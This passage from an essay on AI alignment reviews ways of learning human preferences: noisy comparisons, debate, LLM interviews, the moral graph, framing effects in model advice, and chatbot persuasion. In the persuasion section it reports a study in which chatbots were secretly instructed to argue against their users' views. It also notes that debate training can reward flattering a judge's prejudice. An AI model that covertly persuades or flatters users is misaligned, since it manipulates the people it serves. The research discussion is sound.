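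Discarding slight preferences gives a clearer signal but loses information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had a preference. If people choose A 60% of the time, a developer learns that the two answers are about equally good and that it isn't worth changing the language model much to get more answers like A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a weak preference can be reasonable when the variation comes from people weighing legitimate considerations.

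Better models could keep this information and make allowance for noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ratings of how much better one answer is, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. The second method held up well in tests where close pairs were more likely to have the wrong label. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give each rater *k* a trust parameter α*ₖ*:

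P(rater *k* prefers A) = σ(α*ₖ*[*s*(A) − *s*(B)]).

With a gap of 1.10, someone with a parameter of 1 chooses A 75% of the time, someone with 0 chooses at random, and someone with −1 chooses A 25% of the time. Giving each rater a parameter can reduce the influence of people who answer carelessly on every subject, but it is less useful if the same person has firm views on some subjects and none on others. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in the inconsistency ratio as differences between raters. Age, education and politics predicted almost none of that variance.

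A model could also include the wording of the question, if the developer varies the wording and records it. Such checks need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. Giving different raters different wordings requires no extra ratings, only the work of writing the alternatives.

In the earlier example, such a model would correctly find a gap of 1.10 under one wording and −0.20 under the other. The developer would still have to decide which gap to use in training. If one wording had misled people, the developer could discard the ratings collected under it. If both were fair, the developer could follow Bernheim and Rangel's rule and rank A above B only if people prefer A under every wording. That rule would leave these two answers unranked, so the developer would have no reason to train the language model towards either.

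## Can AI systems learn from people's reasons and basic values instead?

If raters' preference between two answers reverses under an equivalent wording, collecting more such ratings won't settle which answer is better. A developer could instead give raters arguments to consider before they choose, or interview them about what they care about, as a decision analyst would. Giving every rater two hours with a human analyst would be far too expensive, but a language model can interview thousands of people at once.

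Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected the question "Do you prefer A or B?" to elicit mostly quick, intuitive judgements. They thought a developer might get better answers by asking which option people prefer "in light of argument S". Suppose A is a confident answer to a medical question, B is a hedged one, and S is the argument that A gives the dose for the wrong age group. A rater who would have picked A for its clarity can reconsider after reading S. The rater's answer is still a comparison, so the developer can train a reward model on it in the usual way.

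Irving and Askell proposed that raters weigh reasons that someone else has supplied rather than write general rules, because people can often judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Raters also don't have to put their own reasons into words, the step that seems to have misled the students who chose posters.

### Debate

The arguments could come from a training method called debate, in which two AI models defend different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the developer trains the models to win. Irving and Askell give the example of someone deciding where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the Bali model replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska model has no answer. The traveller knew neither fact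 but can follow both. Proponents hope that honest debaters will usually win, because a good opponent can expose a lie.

Whether debate helps depends on the judge. A judge who drops a prejudice when someone points it out will reach better verdicts after a debate. But a judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will reward the model that flatters it, and training will produce more flattery. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to 32%.

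Their own informal trials had mixed results. In one game, two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only a single pixel for each side. The honest player usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest expert never noticed. Letting a judge ask questions fixed this in the next debate.

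Later experiments used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading one written argument for each side did not help people answer. But when Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate over several rounds and quote the story, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

These questions had correct answers, and the quotations gave judges something to check. A resident could similarly learn from a debate about the river plans that dredging would close the boatyards. Debate would be less help in deciding whether herons matter more than jobs, where the winner may simply be the better speaker. Irving and Askell suggest testing debate on value questions that have only a partial answer. For example, nobody knows whether an employer should interview a particular applicant, but most people agree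 that the decision shouldn't depend on whether the applicant's name sounds black or white. Debate could also be tested on framing effects. If it improves judgement, it should narrow the gap between the answers of people who read about lives saved and those who read about deaths.

### Five minutes with an interviewer

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 chose its next question after each reply. It asked one group open questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and made up borderline cases for a third to judge. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict how the person would judge new cases, and the person judged the same cases.

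The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method and subject. Interviews led to better predictions than no information on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the made-up cases gave a statistically significant improvement. Interviews also beat a paragraph that people wrote about their own preferences in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed counted too. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

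The paragraphs show why stated rules need checking against cases. One person wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu. A decision analyst would ask about this contradiction, but the interviewing model had no step for doing so. The method borrows the analyst's questions but leaves GPT-4 to weigh the objectives against one another, and GPT-4 doesn't report the weights it used.

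Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. On the test cases, people who had talked to the model said yes about as often as people who had written a paragraph, which is mildly reassuring. But with groups of this size, the difference on any one question has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only a large shift or one repeated across many questions would have been detectable. The comparison group had also just put their preferences into words, so the comparison could not detect any effect that writing and talking share.

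More recent projects try to infer values without asking about them directly. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game about privacy, and a model built a moral profile of each player. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café for a 50% discount, and the researchers compared the answers with the model's predictions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with a chatbot. When its assessment differed from a person's own, the researchers asked whether the person had a blind spot or the model had made a mistake. This is hard to answer because someone who accepts the model's view may have learned something or only deferred to it.

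### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports an attempt to combine many people's values into a guide for training one model. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each person picked a difficult request that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

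A GPT-4 interviewer then asked about the reasons behind the answer. If someone offered a slogan, it might ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It turned the replies into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The card leaves out anything that matters only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may need one that is open, but they value a place where the two can talk intimately. Decision analysts also separate means from ends.

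The next step has no counterpart in decision analysis. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. In the river town, a story might describe a resident who wanted low bills for everyone and came to care more about the households that can't afford them. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows form the moral graph, and PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, uses them to find the highest-ranked values.

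PageRank counts indirect votes as well as direct ones. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gets credit from both judgements. In the abortion case, "informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top as the researchers added more people's votes. It slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. So the method may pick out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand, although this is a single example.

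The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. These are good results for a subject as divisive as abortion, but nobody asked the participants again a few weeks later.

The stories are a bigger weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have been agreeing with a well-written story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing some participants a story that moves from value A to value B and others an equally persuasive story that moves from B to A. If most people in each group saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect the writing. The graph contained just one small circle, but until this is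 tested, that is only weak evidence of a shared moral view, because one model wrote all the stories and may have favoured the same values throughout.

The graph's arrows also rank values without showing how much of each is at stake, a problem that swing weights avoid. The graph might guide a chatbot to consider poorer households before average bills, but it can't show whether restoring another 30% of the habitat is worth $80 a year.

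### Are preferences the wrong thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should not treat preferences as basic. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People construct it from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, so a developer who records only the preference can't tell how it should extend to new cases. Yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on making AI follow human values, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

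Choices alone may not even reveal what someone prefers. AI researchers often model choices with the same formula as the one with a trust parameter, here called β, and treat the gap between the scores as a gap in utility, *U*(A) − *U*(B). If someone picks A 75% of the time, β times this gap is 1.10, and several accounts of the person fit equally well:

| β | *U*(A) − *U*(B) | Account of the person |
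|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Clearly prefers A but is fairly unreliable |
| 2 | 0.55 | Slightly prefers A and is more reliable |
| −1 | −1.10 | Prefers B but tends to choose the worse option |

The last account is absurd, but it is consistent with the choices, so researchers have to exclude it by assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and so giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. This is reasonable for a tax return, but the poster experiment shows that longer thought does not always bring people closer to what they will want later.

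One proposed model of choice has three stages. A person evaluates the options separately on each value, tries to put these evaluations on a common scale, and then decides. This is close to multiattribute analysis, except that the middle stage can fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, but a reward model would still give each one a score.

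Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. Under such norms, an assistant that helps residents think about the river might have to treat both plans impartially, even if residents gave higher ratings to an assistant that agreed with them. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a survey of this literature, Julia Li (2026) warns that the results may depend on what resources a community has for negotiating, which could favour groups that are already well organised.

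Defenders of preference learning can point to several ways to repair it. Researchers can correct preferences for known biases, exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, or ask people which preferences they would prefer to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out these repairs and objects that each relies on a judgement from outside the theory of preference about what counts as a bias or as full information. The paper proposes building explicit models of what a value is instead, so that an AI system could tell a lasting value from a passing craving.

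This objection is correct, but it applies to the alternatives too. Klingefjord and colleagues had to decide that "abortion is murder" is a slogan with a value behind it, not a value itself, and many people who say it would disagree. A stronger reply is that a list of someone's values needs testing, usually by checking whether it predicts what the person chooses, which is how Li and colleagues judged their interviews. Preference learning also doesn't require hasty preferences, since a rater who has just heard a good debate still produces a comparison. Edelman and colleagues describe approaches like theirs as "still mostly theoretical", whereas developers already train products on comparisons. For now, it makes sense to use people's reasons to extend their preferences to new cases, and their verdicts to check that the extension is right.

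### A framing effect in the adviser

A model that helps people reflect may react to wording, as people do. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether to go ahead. Some prompts gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and others gave the matching chance of failure, 40%. The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

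The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, from 21.6% for the most consistent model to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. When the wording described failure, models usually moved from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. A resident who mentions a 40% chance that the new wetland plants will die may therefore get more discouraging advice than a neighbour who mentions a 60% chance that they will live.

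The researchers then tried two remedies on three of the models, using more conversational prompts.

| Prompt | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Chance of success or of failure | 34.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to look past the framing | 22.8% |
| Both chances stated together | 6.7% |
| Identical prompt, repeated | 7.1% |

Stating both chances reduced the disagreement to the level of ordinary variation between repeated answers. DeKay found that complete descriptions also shrink framing effects in people, but by less. An assistant could easily restate a user's odds both ways before giving advice.

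Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice can still be bad. The model may also learn something about the user from the wording. Someone who describes a plan by its chance of failure may be worried about failure, and a good adviser might respond to that. It would be better for the model to ask about the worry than to let it lower the recommendation unnoticed.

### How far can a chatbot move people?

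The remaining danger is an assistant that argues for one side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

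Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did mention it, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the openly persuasive chatbot. People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

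The 1-point result is reassuring about a chatbot that helps with recipes and spreadsheets. It is much less reassuring about one that helps people reflect, because they would come to it to discuss the question at issue, often at length. In this respect, a reflective interview is closer to the open conversation. But the people in that conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, whereas a slanted interviewer might seem neutral.

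A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to this case. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account.

| Type of contact | Shift in views (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income | 0.034 |
| Set discussion of social media with a favourable slant | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later |
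| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

A slanted discussion moved people about five times as much as the covert arguments did, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. More than half of the shift from the discussion remained three weeks later. This is the best available indication of how much a biased reflection assistant could sway people.

Other persuasion studies suggest the risk extends beyond one chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but models instructed to strengthen those views failed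 to do so. An assistant might therefore leave residents doubting a sound preference without giving them a better one.

### Safeguards for an AI interviewer

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) answers the objection that powerful people could use personal AI advisers to manipulate users. Lang argues that the proposed design would rule out interference by third parties, provided that developers adhere to it. Users would need some way to check that developers do so.

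Velez and colleagues propose, but did not test, audits in which outsiders regularly send chatbots the same prompts and look for changes in the replies. Orchinik and Rand (2026), whom they cite, report that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. Researchers have retested people weeks after persuasive conversations, but neither the interviews of Li and colleagues nor the moral graph included such a retest. Restating odds both ways has the clearest evidence, but it protects against only one kind of framing in the model's own advice.

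For people who lack a settled view, Kanwal and Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment* and argue that developers should govern how contact with AI changes preferences, because preferences can't be treated as fixed targets. Developers would have to measure the change, which AI interviewers make much easier. With human analysts, the council could afford to interview only 15 residents for each order of topics. With 1,500 AI interviews for each order, in a larger town, the standard error of the difference between the two orders would fall from 18 percentage points to less than 2.

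But one model could slant all 3,000 residents' answers the same way, and varying the order of topics would not reveal it. Human analysts at least have different biases. The council would also need to assign residents at random to models from different developers, leave some with no interviewer, and then ask everyone again a few weeks later.
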